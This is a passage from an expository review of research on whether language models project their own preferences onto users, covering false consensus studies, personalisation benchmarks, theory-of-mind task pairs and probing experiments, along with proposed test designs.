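A model may recognise an experiment even if the prompt doesn't name it. Claude recognised that the story about Adu's flower was based on a false-belief task without being told. Disguising the test as ordinary work is safer. For example, the prompt could list a colleague's last ten lunch orders, say which dishes she finished and which she left, and ask what to order for her today. In a separate copy of the conversation, the tester can ask the model whether the request looks like a test. Because that question may itself make the model more likely to say yes, the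 tester should also ask it about genuine requests and compare how often the model says yes to each.

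## Predicting what users want when they have not said

In the food-request task, Mr. Jones's story and the test with Nadia's teas, the prompt contains evidence of what the other person likes. An assistant often has no such evidence, as when someone asks for a colleague's birthday present, a baby name or a better version of a letter and says nothing about taste. The assistant has to guess, and it could base its guess on its own preference. That would bias its answer in the same direction as projection, but such a guess is not always an error.

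### How psychologists measure the false consensus effect

People who choose an option tend to give higher estimates of how common that choice is than people who reject it. This is called the *false consensus effect*. In *The "False Consensus Effect"*, Ross, Greene and House (1977) gave each of 320 Stanford students one of four stories that end in a choice. In one, a man asks you whether you like your local supermarket. After you praise it, he reveals that he has filmed you and wants to use the film in an advertisement. The students who read this story estimated what percentage of their peers would sign a release, then said whether they would sign it themselves.

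Those who would sign estimated on average that 75.6% of people would sign, compared with 57.3% among those who would not. The size of the effect is the difference, 18.3 percentage points. Both groups thought most people would sign, so people can show the effect even when they think their own choice is unusual.

The average difference across the four stories was 17.2 points. In a second study, Ross and colleagues asked 80 students about their own habits, fears, preferences and expectations, and how common they thought each was among students. The estimates differed in the expected direction on 32 of 34 items.

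### The effect in language models

In *People will agree what I think* (2024, published at the NAACL conference in 2025), Choi, Hong and Kim gave the same four stories to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B between February and June 2024. Each model played 40 students, half Korean and half European American, with equal numbers of men and women.

Measuring the effect requires some participants who choose each option, but in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and story, all 40 characters made the same choice. Choi and colleagues therefore wrote each option in turn into the conversation as if the model had chosen it, then asked the model what percentage of the character's peers would choose each one. The table shows how many percentage points higher the estimate for an option was when the model had supposedly chosen it.

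| | Supermarket | Term paper | Traffic ticket | Space programme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 1977 | 18.3 | 21.5 | 20.1 | 8.9 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4 | 8.3 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 20.0 | 7.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 25.5 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.0 | 11.3 | 0.0 | 17.8 | 7.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40.5 | 0.9 | 9.3 | 3.3 | 13.5 |

Twelve of the models' 16 differences were statistically significant. The effect was smaller on average in the models than in the students, but it varied far more from story to story.

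The researchers supplied the choice, which was often the opposite of what the model chose freely, so these results do not show that the models projected their own preferences. The traffic ticket story allows a comparison with the models' real choices. A driver caught speeding receives a ticket full of mistakes and can either pay $20 or contest it in court. GPT-4, Claude and Mixtral contested the ticket every time, yet their average estimates of how many of their peers would pay ranged from 57% to 70%. If they had assumed that others shared their preference, they would have expected most people to contest it.

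The estimates also depended heavily on the rest of the prompt. When Choi and colleagues followed the supplied choice with an argument for the other option, the effect in the supermarket story reversed in all four models. Claude's went from 25.5 points to −29.5. Adding an irrelevant paragraph about unicorns raised Llama 2's from 1 point to 37. Asking the models to reason first cut Claude's effect in the supermarket story to about 7 points but left GPT-4's at 8.

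A useful control would attribute the supplied choice to another student. If the estimate moved just as far, the model would be giving no special weight to its own choice and treating it as evidence about students in general, which may be reasonable.

### Why your own choice is evidence about other people

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that the false consensus effect need not be a mistake. The more popular an option is, the more likely a randomly chosen person is to choose it, so one person's choice, including your own, is some evidence of how popular it is. Dawes (1999) points out that people call this inference a "false consensus effect" only when the single observation is about the person making it.

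Suppose that you choose ginger tea over chamomile and know nothing about anyone else's taste. Let *p* be the share of people who would choose ginger. Before you choose, every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely (a *uniform prior*), so your best estimate is one half. The probability that a random person chooses ginger is *p*, so your own choice makes each value more credible in proportion to its size. The probability density of *p* changes from 1 to 2*p*, where the 2 keeps the total probability at 1. Your new best estimate is the average of *p* under that density:

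∫₀¹ *p* × 2*p* d*p* = 2/3

By the same reasoning, someone who chose chamomile would estimate that one third of people choose ginger. Two people who both reason correctly can therefore give estimates 33 points apart, almost twice the average difference among the Stanford students. The only larger figure in the table above is Mixtral's 40.5 points in the supermarket story.

The students presumably knew something about their peers, which should have made the difference smaller. If two people have seen the same *n* others choose, and *k* of those chose ginger, the best estimates are (*k* + 2)/(*n* + 3) for the one who chose ginger and (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 3) for the one who chose chamomile, a difference of 1/(*n* + 3). The students' estimates differed by 17 points, which is about what this formula gives for *n* = 3. Most students know more about their peers than that, so they may well have relied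 too much on their own choices.

Krueger and Clement (1994) tested this more directly in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*. They asked 97 students whether they agreed that "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly" and how many people would agree. Each student then learned how one other student, supposedly picked at random, had answered, and later estimated again. If the students had followed Dawes's reasoning, the two answers would have counted equally. But the student's own answer made a 21-point difference to the final estimate, and the other student's made a difference of about 10 points.

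In another experiment, neither warning students about the bias nor showing them the true percentage after every estimate removed it. Students with unusual answers relied on their own answers as much as students with typical ones did. This was a mistake, because the less typical you are, the less your own choice reveals about other people.

Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *The False Consensus Effect*, found that people's tendency to assume others choose as they do depends on how easily they can use evidence of others' choices. They put 128 students in groups of four. Each student decided whether to start a lottery that the whole group would pay for, then estimated how many of the 12 people in the other groups had done so. An exact answer earned €15. When students saw how many people in their own group had started a lottery, they gave their own choice less weight than other people's. When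 they saw only their own winnings, from which they could have worked out the same number, their estimates leaned towards their own choice. Engelmann and Strobel conclude that the bias arises because people fail to process information that takes effort to extract, not because they are egocentric.

A model could have the same weakness. It might follow a plainly stated preference but fall back on its own when it has to infer the user's preference from, say, a list of past orders.

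### How much a model's own choice reveals

Dawes's calculation assumes that you are a typical member of the group, as if someone had picked you at random. A language model is not a randomly chosen user. Its choice may reveal more about its users than one person's choice would, because it has learned from the writing of millions of people, or it may reveal less, because training can give a model tastes that few people share.

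In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, published in May 2026 by the labour economics institute IZA, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues showed Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories covered work, family, hobbies and death, and differed in details such as income and age at death. The main analysis used 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs.

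Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person 66% of the time when it answered at once and 68% when it reasoned first. Given the study's estimates of how noisy and how varied people's answers are, the model's immediate choice predicts a person's choice about as well as a majority vote of five random people would, and its reasoned choice does about as well as a vote of nine.

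Part of the model's advantage is consistency. When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, they repeated their choice 74% of the time, while GPT-5.4 repeated its own at least 92% of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that the model also identifies the majority's true preference in 86% to 92% of pairs. It is less reliable at judging how much people care about each detail. When it reasoned before answering, it valued a longer life, relative to income, more than twice as highly as people did.

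These may not be GPT-5.4's own preferences, though. The prompt began with "You are an adult American", so the model may have been predicting what an American would say. To find out how much its own preference reveals, the researchers would also have to ask what it would choose as an assistant.

A model can know what most people want without knowing what a particular user wants. Abdel Haq and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and then their answers to eight questions about matters such as risk, money and long life. The model's choices changed, but they matched the person's hardly any better. With all the information, agreement rose from 66% to 68% for immediate answers and fell from 68% to 67% for reasoned ones. On average, one person in five truly prefers the less popular life in a pair, and the model was not very good at identifying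 those people.

For some kinds of text, a model's own choice is a misleading guide to what users want. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), whose author discloses a business interest in the question, reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between product descriptions written by people and by models. All five chose GPT-4's descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, but people chose them only 36% of the time. An assistant choosing for a user would therefore do better to pick the human-written description, even if it preferred GPT-4's.

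The models in that experiment are old, but newer ones also have unusual preferences. Wang and colleagues found that models generally prefer explaining concepts over giving relationship advice. An assistant that assumed users shared this preference would be wrong about anyone who came for advice.

### A test for unreasonable reliance on its own preference

How much an assistant should rely on its own preference to predict a user's depends on the subject and on how much evidence it has about the user. Suppose a tester trains one copy of an assistant to favour ginger tea and another to favour chamomile, then has each predict which tea Nadia will choose. With no evidence about her, the copies may reasonably make different predictions. The difference should shrink as they receive more examples of her choices.

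Dawes's formula gives a benchmark. If each copy starts with a uniform prior about Nadia and counts its own preference as one of her choices, their predictions differ by 1/(*n* + 3) after *n* of her choices.

| Choices by Nadia that the assistant has seen | Reasonable difference between the copies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33 points |
| 1 | 25 points |
| 4 | 14 points |
| 10 | 8 points |
| 20 | 4 points |

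This benchmark is lenient, because Nadia's own choices are much better evidence of her taste than the assistant's are. If the copies still differ by 20 points after ten choices, they are giving their own preferences too much weight. The tester should ask the copies for probabilities as well as a choice of tea, because copies that always name the likelier tea could disagree every time even if their estimates barely differ.

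Strong evidence will eventually outweigh almost any bias, so a shrinking difference does not prove that the assistant reasons well. Its initial estimate also has to be right. For the life stories, an estimate of two thirds that a person would agree with GPT-5.4's choice happens to be almost exactly correct. An assistant that likes GPT-4's product descriptions should estimate about a 36% chance that a person would choose them. A tester can measure the true rates by asking people, then check whether the assistant relies more on its own preferences where they better predict what people choose. The students in Krueger and Clement's experiment would have failed this check.

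The tester should also present the same evidence in two forms, as Engelmann and Strobel did. One prompt could state that Nadia chose chamomile eight times out of ten, and another could contain ten café receipts. If the copies differ only when they have to read the receipts, the assistant is having trouble extracting the evidence, and a summary of Nadia's choices might help. If they differ just as much with the plain statement, the assistant is giving its own preference too much weight even when better evidence is easy to use.

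### How assistants misjudge individual users

Studies of personalisation show that assistants often get users wrong. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, August 2026) introduced a benchmark, MirageBench, in which twelve models each read three facts about an invented user, such as a job and a hobby or two, then carried out six tasks, including choosing a birthday present and describing the user's home. Claude Opus 4.7 sorted the 143,616 claims the models made about the 150 users. A person who checked 400 of these claims agreed with Claude 95% of the time about whether a claim assumed too much.

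The share of claims without an adequate basis in the three facts ranged from 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for Qwen3 8B. On average, 10.5% of claims were stereotypes and 31.1% were inventions. The share of claims without an adequate basis was lowest for the gift, at 27%, where a model could suggest a chalk bag for someone who climbs, and highest for the home, at 58%.

The high rates partly reflect the tasks, since nobody can describe a stranger's home or write a letter of recommendation from three facts without making something up. Claims also counted as unsupported even if they happened to be true of the user. But the models seemed able to identify what the facts supported. When Sun and colleagues asked them only to list what they could infer, the same judge found fault with less than 5% of the inferences.

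One typical invention was a home with "warm lighting, comfortable seating, a few plants". This might be the model's own idea of a nice home, its idea of what everyone likes, or the sort of thing people write when they describe homes. To find out, a tester could ask the model to describe the home it would choose for itself and the home of an average person, then see which its descriptions of users' homes resemble more.

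In a smaller trial, Sun and colleagues tracked what models stored about a user over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profile grew from about 19 inferred traits to 125. The model kept "urban professional lifestyle" even after the user described visiting a big city for the first time, which should have led it to revise that guess. But the trial used only two invented users, and the prompt told the models to keep what they had already stored.

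*PACIFIC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can infer a preference the user has never mentioned. For example, someone who finds parties draining and avoids small talk probably won't enjoy a rooftop mixer. The model read five of a user's preferences from other areas of life and then picked one of four options. When all five reflected the personality trait that mattered for the question, the model was right 63% of the time. When they reflected a mixture of traits, as a real history would, it was right 29% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing.

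With no information about the user, the model scored 27.5%, close to chance, on questions where the right answer suited an extravert. When it was given five preferences reflecting mixed traits, its score fell to 2.5%, so far below chance that something must have drawn it away from the right answer. A fixed preference of the model's own is an unlikely cause, because that should have lowered the score just as much when there was no history. The irrelevant preferences probably misled it. A tester who saw only the 2.5% might have concluded that the model had introverted preferences and attributed them to everyone.

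Models can also misjudge what a whole group wants. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) used 29 tests in which organisations had asked 2,073 people to choose between designs, such as those for apps and websites. GPT-4.1 simulated the participants and picked the same overall favourite as the real ones in 53% of 78 tasks. GPT-5.2 did so in 65%, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Detailed descriptions of the participants had little effect. The researchers are affiliated with UXtweak, a company that runs tests with real users, so they have an interest in the result.

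GPT-5.4 did much better at identifying which of two lives most people would prefer. The models and measures differ, but the subject probably matters too, because people have written much more about what makes a good life than about which of two particular app screens looks better.

### Which of these errors are projection?

A study can identify projection only if it measures the model's own preference. The table also includes *Leto*, the study of a memory system whose agents often ignored preferences in their input.

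| Study | What goes wrong | Does it measure the model's own preference? |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Estimates about others follow a choice in the prompt | In part: it records what the models' characters choose, but bases the effect on supplied choices |
| Sun and colleagues | Stereotyping, and inventing traits | No |
| Zhao, Li and colleagues | Failing to infer an unstated preference | No |
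| Kuric and colleagues | Misjudging a group's favourite | No |
| *Leto* | Failing to use a stated preference | No |

Wang and colleagues and Blumer and colleagues, by contrast, measured models' own preferences carefully but did not ask the models to predict anyone else's. Baby names would be an easy topic for testing both, since Blumer and colleagues already know which names their models favour and parents do ask assistants for suggestions. Projection may explain many of these errors, but none of the studies establishes that it does. The best candidates are the details that models invent about a user's home, because models have so little besides their own preferences to draw on there.

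### Do scores on the children's tasks predict these errors?

A simple desire task would be useful if it could predict which assistants will misjudge their users. The studies above provide no evidence that it can. *CogToM* and *CoMMET* adapt the children's tasks, MirageBench and *PACIFIC* test personalisation, and none of the four does both.

Comparing scores from separate studies would not help much. Scores on *CoMMET*'s desire stories differ too little between models to explain why some misjudge users more than others. The food-request scores in *CogToM* vary more, but the weakest models were small and old, and small models do worse at most things. Qwen3 8B, one of the smallest models in MirageBench, also made the most unsupported claims. A correlation between the two kinds of test could therefore just reflect differences in general capability.

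Estimating a correlation across models also requires many models. Sun and colleagues found a correlation of −0.60 between how often their 12 models admitted to unsupported claims and how often the judge found them, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.90 to +0.06. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, a researcher would need about 29 models, and more if several came from the same developer.

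A better study would look for the link within a single model, where general ability stays the same. It could work like this:

1. Choose about 40 features on which people's tastes differ, such as the length of a letter, the formality of a greeting or whether a present is practical. For each one, measure the model's own preference and what it thinks most people want.
2. Recruit several hundred people and record their preferences on the same features. For each feature, include people who agree with the model and people who don't.
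3. Give the model short prediction tasks like the one with Nadia's teas, showing it zero, two, ten or 20 of a person's past choices. Calculate the projection effect for each feature.
4. Give the model real work for the same people, such as editing a letter or suggesting a present, with the same amount of evidence. Ask human raters who do not know the model's preference how far each result leans towards one side of the feature.
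5. Check whether the features with the largest projection effects in the short tasks are also the ones on which the model's work leans furthest towards its own taste.
6. Train copies of the model with opposite preferences on a few features and repeat both parts. If the preference is the cause, the errors should change direction in the predictions and in the work.

The raters in step 4 should be people. A model from another developer would not be a safe substitute, because all five models in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* preferred the same descriptions, regardless of developer. A judge that shares the assistant's preferences might rate a short, formal letter as just what a chatty user wanted.

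The last two steps could give different results. The short tasks might identify the right features even if the model's preference does not cause its errors. For example, some kinds of taste might be hard for it to infer. The tasks would then still help predict where an assistant will go wrong, but training away its preferences would not fix the errors. If the short tasks did not identify the right features, a developer would have to test the letters and the presents directly.

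## What a pass or a failure shows

Suppose an assistant picks the right tea for Nadia in 95% of trials, including those where its own favourite is a different tea. A tester could draw three conclusions, each bolder than the last:

- The model answers questions like these correctly.
- The model has a general ability to keep its own preferences apart from other people's.
- The model holds two distinct internal representations, one of what it favours and one of what Nadia favours.

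A passing score supports the claim that the model can distinguish others' preferences from its own on questions like these, provided that it hasn't memorised the answers. To claim a general ability, the tester also needs results from tests involving letters, films and presents. No score can settle whether the model represents these preferences separately inside itself, because two models can give the same answers for different reasons.

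Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that seems to multiply but looks up each product in a table. Adding every question it gets wrong to the table would raise its score, but it still wouldn't be multiplying. Hu and colleagues therefore want tests to target the computation behind the answers. With AGENT, one benchmark they recommend, researchers can train a system on scenes where a character saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking round a pit, then test it on scenes where the character saves effort by going through a hole in a barrier. A system that had learned only about bridges would fail this test.

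Someone choosing an assistant mostly needs to know whether it can keep track of her preferences in every kind of work she gives it, even if it does so in an unusual way. Internal representations matter more to developers, who can better predict where an error will recur if they know its cause.

### What a toddler's task loses as text

In the food-request task, the child had just eaten the crackers and could see a bowl of them. Some of the older children held out food and then snatched it back, so they evidently found it hard to give up. *CogToM* replaces this with a sentence saying that "you" love cookies. The model has to disregard that information without giving up any food.

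Using a preference the model already has supplies part of what the test otherwise lacks. The prompt doesn't mention that the model favours ginger tea, so any bias towards ginger comes from the model itself, though it may still be nothing like a toddler's appetite.

The toddler also had to infer what the adult wanted from her face and voice, then remember it until the adult held out her hand. Ayaka's story describes those reactions in words, and Sam's states which snack he likes. A tester can require some of this inference by describing only what people do, such as which food they finish.

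Text can make a task harder as well as easier. A child watching a scene can attend to some parts and ignore others, but readers tend to assume that a writer mentioned each detail for a reason. Hu and colleagues use the example of Ullman's story about a transparent bag of popcorn with a misleading label. If the story adds that the woman who finds the bag cannot smell or taste the popcorn, a reader may start to think that she will rely on the label. This detail is true of almost any closed bag, and someone watching the scene would not think about it.

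The sentence about loving cookies could have the same effect. A model that has learned to be cooperative may treat it as a hint that the cookies matter to the answer. To check, the tester could move the sentence to the start of the story, among several other facts about "you". If the model then stops choosing cookies, its errors depended on how prominent the sentence was.

Despite these losses, text tasks are still a useful test for an assistant that works in text. Such an assistant doesn't need to read a user's face, because it learns what she wants from what she writes or pastes in, such as a statement that she likes long letters or three letters she was pleased with. Competing preferences are also common in this work. A developer's instructions may favour short answers when the user wants detail, or one document may describe several people's tastes. A model that gives Ayaka a cookie because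 the prompt mentioned cookies could easily make a similar mistake in these cases.

Ayaka's story is a poor basis for comparing models with children, because a model that passes has not done what an 18-month-old does, and one that fails is not at the level of a 14-month-old. An assistant that takes part in video calls would need a test with faces and voices.

### Passing one task and failing its twin

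One way to test whether a model has a general ability is to give it two tasks with the same logic but different content. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) does this with one task about fruit and another about films.

In the fruit task, Jason stands next to a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The prompt gives the contents of each container, what Jason believes is in each, and which fruits he likes. The model predicts which container he will open. Jason should walk to the basket only if he thinks it has a fruit he likes and the box doesn't.

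In the film task, a man at a festival can see a film that starts in five minutes or another that starts in 90. Each is an action film, a romance or both. The wait replaces the walk in the fruit task, so each of the fruit task's 243 versions has an exact counterpart in the film task.

Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o's predictions with those of a rule-based model of how people reason, not with real people's answers. According to a draft of the paper, GPT-4o's predictions matched the rule-based model's in 87% of the fruit versions but only 60% of the film versions. The correlation between its answers to the two tasks was 0.48, but it should have been close to 1 if GPT-4o had applied the same reasoning to both.

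The rules choose the box in 85% of versions, so a program that always answered "box" would have scored nearly as well as GPT-4o's 87%. But GPT-4o did not always answer "box". The draft also reports how often GPT-4o agreed with simpler rules, such as always choosing the nearer container. These percentages can be used to work out where it made its errors, assuming that a rule which ignores distance and waiting makes no prediction when both options are equally good.

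| | Fruit: agreed with the rules | Films: agreed with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| The character's beliefs and tastes favour one option (72 versions) | 68 | 61 |
| Both options are equally good, so he should take the nearer or sooner one (171 versions) | 144 | 85 |
| All 243 versions | 212 (87%) | 146 (60%) |

Most of the drop comes from versions where the options differ only in the walk or the wait. In those versions, GPT-4o chose the earlier film half the time, as if waiting 90 minutes were no inconvenience. When the man's tastes mattered, it did nearly as well with films as with fruit.

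The wording may also have contributed. Muchovej, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks*, published the prompts for an earlier account of the same experiments. The fruit question is about which container the character "would" take fruit from, while the film question is about which screening he "should" go to, so the questions may differ slightly in meaning even if the tasks have the same logic.

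#### Working backwards from a choice

The result most relevant to preferences comes from running the tasks in reverse. Muchovej and colleagues told GPT-4o what the character believed and what he chose, then asked what he liked. Its answers about fruit barely predicted its answers about films, with a correlation of 0.18. When GPT-4o inferred beliefs instead, the correlation was 0.78.

This result is weaker evidence against GPT-4o's understanding of desires than it looks, because many of the choices reveal little about taste. If Jason opens a box that he thinks contains both fruits, he might prefer either one. GPT-4o could then fall back on different assumptions about fruit and films without misunderstanding anything. A fairer comparison would use only choices that reveal a preference, as when Jason walks past a box that he thinks contains apples to reach a basket that he thinks contains oranges.

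Muchovej and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o's predictions fitted its inferences within a single task. If a model expects people who like oranges to walk to the basket more often than people who don't, then seeing Jason walk there should make it more confident that he likes oranges. Bayes' rule gives the exact relationship:

P(he likes oranges, given his choice) ∝ P(his choice, given that he likes oranges) × P(he likes oranges)

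A model can pass this test without reasoning like a person. For example, a model that expected people to walk towards fruit they hate would pass if it also inferred that Jason hated the fruit he walked towards.

In the fruit task, the desires GPT-4o inferred did not correlate positively with those implied by its own predictions. In the film task, the correlation was 0.57. A more lenient check tested whether GPT-4o, given a desire it had inferred from a choice, would predict that same choice. It did so for 58% of the fruit inferences and 83% of the film inferences. Even a consistent model might score below 100%, because some of the choices can't be explained by anything Jason likes. For example, if he thinks both containers hold only apples, his taste in fruit can't explain why he would cross the room.

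The experiments are good evidence that GPT-4o did not apply one set of principles to both tasks, but much weaker evidence that it confuses people's desires. Muchovej and colleagues expect other language models to behave similarly, but they tested only a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is now old.

The method would suit the item about Nadia's teas well. The tester could write a matching item in which she chooses between three fonts, with the same counts and the same questions word for word. If the model projects its own taste in tea but not in fonts, the tester should first check that its preferences are equally strong in both. If they are, a good score on fonts is weak evidence of how the model will handle tea. The tester could also reverse each item, stating what Nadia likes and asking what she will choose.

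### When a failure hides an ability

A model can fail a test even though it has the ability being tested. Psychologists use the term *task demands* for what a test requires besides that ability, such as understanding the question, remembering several facts or holding back a response. Demands are different from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic problem more difficult, while turning it into a story about shopping adds a demand that has little to do with arithmetic.

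In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested whether task demands affect weaker models more. They gave 13 open models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the same problems in a more demanding and a less demanding form.

| Problem | More demanding | Less demanding |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a pattern of digits | Write the answer | Assign the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones |
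| Solve a trick question | Write the answer | Assign the right answer a higher probability than the tempting one |
| Predict the last word of a passage | Answer a question about which word comes next | Assign the word a high probability as the passage's next word |
| Recognise the grammatical sentence | Answer a question about which of two sentences is better | Assign the grammatical sentence a higher probability |

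In one of the trick questions, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, though the tempting answer is $3.

Models generally did better on the less demanding form, and the gap tended to be larger for smaller models. The Pythia models were the main exception. Hu and Frank also used the digit patterns and the last words to test copies of OLMo 7B saved during training. Both abilities showed up in earlier copies when the test used the less demanding form.

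None of these problems involved other people's minds, and none of the models had further training to follow instructions, so the results don't show how much task demands affect a current assistant's answers about Nadia. They do give a reason to doubt that a small model's failure shows it lacks the ability being tested. One such failure is Qwen-7B-Chat's 5% on *CogToM*'s food-request questions, which required more than knowing what Ayaka liked.

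A less demanding version would end with "The food Ayaka likes best is" and compare the probabilities of "broccoli" and "cookies" as the next word. If Qwen-7B-Chat gave "broccoli" the higher probability, it had the information about Ayaka's taste but did not use it when choosing for her.

Some demands are also harder for people than testers expect. Hu and colleagues point out that people, too, did worse on altered false-belief stories like the one with the transparent bag than on the originals, though still much better than the models.

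#### Is resisting temptation part of the ability?

It isn't obvious whether having to hold back a tempting answer should count as an extra demand. A three-year-old might know what someone else wants but be unable to resist choosing their own favourite. A psychologist studying what the child understands may treat self-control as a distraction and look for a test that doesn't require it.

An assistant has to act on the user's preferences even when they conflict with its own. If it represents a user's preference for long letters but shortens hers anyway, it has failed her. Removing this conflict from the test would isolate what the model represents, but the results would predict its behaviour less well. Hu and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They think strict tests with many complications can be right for a product that might harm its users, but a scientist trying to understand a model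 should isolate one ability at a time.

The item about Nadia can serve both purposes because it has one question about which tea she likes best and another about which tea she should have this afternoon. If the model answers only the first question correctly, a developer should count that as a failure, but it needs a different fix than if the model had answered both incorrectly.

### Looking for two preferences inside a model

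Researchers can look for more direct evidence of two separate representations by training probes on a model's activations. An experiment with Nadia's teas would have four steps:

1. Write prompts in which the model's own favourite and Nadia's vary independently. If the two usually agreed, a probe trained to read one might really be reading the other.
2. Train one probe to read the model's favourite and another to read Nadia's. Test both on people and wordings that they did not see in training.
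3. Look at the mismatched trials. When the model favours ginger and Nadia favours chamomile, the first probe should read ginger and the second chamomile.
4. Change one preference inside the model and see which answers change.

The last step matters because a probe can read information that the model never uses. Nadia's favourite is in the prompt, so the activations very likely contain some trace of it. Researchers change a preference by *steering*, which means adding a pattern to the activations while the model runs. Here they would add the pattern that the probe associates with peppermint being Nadia's favourite, then ask the model about her favourite and its own in separate copies of the conversation.

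| How the model works | Effect of changing its own preference | Effect of changing the preference it attributes to Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps the two separate | Only its answer about itself changes | Only its answer about her changes |
| It uses one representation for both | Both answers change | Both answers change |
| It projects | Both answers change | Only its answer about her changes |
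| It is sycophantic | Only its answer about itself changes | Both answers change |
| It does not use what the probes read | Neither answer changes | Neither answer changes |

If neither answer changes, the steering may also have been too weak or applied in the wrong place. Researchers can add a random pattern of the same size as a control, since almost any large enough disturbance will change a model's answers.

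#### A precedent with beliefs

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, tried something similar with false-belief stories. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only some versions. They followed each story with a statement, such as "The pitcher contains almond milk." One set of probes learned to predict whether the statement was true, and another whether Noor would believe it.

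The model was Mistral 7B, which has many small components called attention heads that move information between words. Probes could read the truth from many of these heads. They could read Noor's belief no better than chance from most heads, but with more than 80% accuracy from one group in the middle layers. Some heads carried enough information for a probe to read the truth and Noor's belief at once, including whether they differed.

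Zhu and colleagues then steered Mistral. Without steering, it answered 95% of questions correctly when the character knew the truth and 33% when the character had a false belief. Steering towards the character believing a statement made almost no difference. Steering towards a combined pattern of the character believing something untrue raised the score on false beliefs to 66% but lowered the score on true beliefs to 85%. Mistral got both versions of a story right 58% of the time, up from 31%, so it had not just switched to always answering that the character was wrong.

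The same steering method worked less well on another model, DeepSeek 7B, where it mostly changed which kind of mistake the model made. DeepSeek's score on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74%, but its score on true beliefs fell from 73% to 63%, and the share of stories with both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%.

This is a good precedent for reading two people's points of view from a model, but a weaker one for changing them separately. The pattern that worked pushed the two beliefs apart instead of changing only one. The main experiments asked three kinds of question, all about the character, so they could not show whether the model's answers about the milk itself stayed the same.

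The "self" in the title of Zhu and colleagues' paper also has a narrow meaning. They treat whatever is true in the story as the model's own belief, which is reasonable when the story establishes the facts. But the story doesn't establish which tea the model favours, so a researcher studying preferences has to determine that from the model's choices before training a probe to detect it.

#### What researchers have found about preferences

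Gilg and colleagues started from a model's choices. Their probe for Gemma 3 27B's preferences between tasks also gave them a pattern for steering the model. By adding the pattern to the words describing one task and subtracting it from the words describing the other, they could raise how often the model chose the first task from about 1% of trials to about 99%. A random pattern had no effect. A tester could use this method to give a model a favourite without mentioning it in the prompt, which avoids the problem with telling the model that "you" love cookies.

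The probe for Qwen 3.5 122B predicted that model's choices even better, but steering with it had no comparable effect, so a probe that predicts preferences can't always be used to change them. The probes also gave true statements higher scores than false ones, so the pattern isn't specific to taste. Steering that makes ginger seem good in general could change the model's answers about both itself and Nadia, even if the model doesn't normally project its own tastes onto her.

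The experiments with characters are the most relevant to Nadia. A probe trained only on the usual assistant predicted the evil character's preferences with a weak correlation of 0.24. But the two characters' preferences had a correlation of −0.15, so a probe that had learned only the assistant's preferences should have produced a negative correlation.

The overlap between characters also has limits. The probes hardly transferred between the usual assistant and a copy of Qwen trained to be sadistic. In *models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier account of the project, the assistant's probe also failed on a sadistic character that Gemma played, with a correlation of −0.16.

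These experiments did not test what happens when the model predicts the choice of someone it is not playing, such as a user. It might use the same mechanisms that its characters share, in effect working out what it would choose if it were Nadia. The two probes would then find nearly the same pattern, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model cannot keep the preferences apart.

Research on emotions suggests how a model could reuse one pattern for different people without mixing them up. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) found patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for emotions such as fear and calm. These patterns follow whichever emotion is relevant at a given point in the text and aren't tied to any one person. The model can still keep track of who feels what by looking back at the places where each emotion came up.

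If preferences work the same way, the model will represent its own taste and Nadia's with the same pattern in different places. A researcher should therefore use the same probe at two places, just before the model answers for itself and just before it answers for her. Steering at only one of those places should then change only one of the answers. Hu and colleagues warn that looking inside a model doesn't remove the need for definitions, so researchers would have to decide beforehand whether one pattern in two places counts as two distinct representations.
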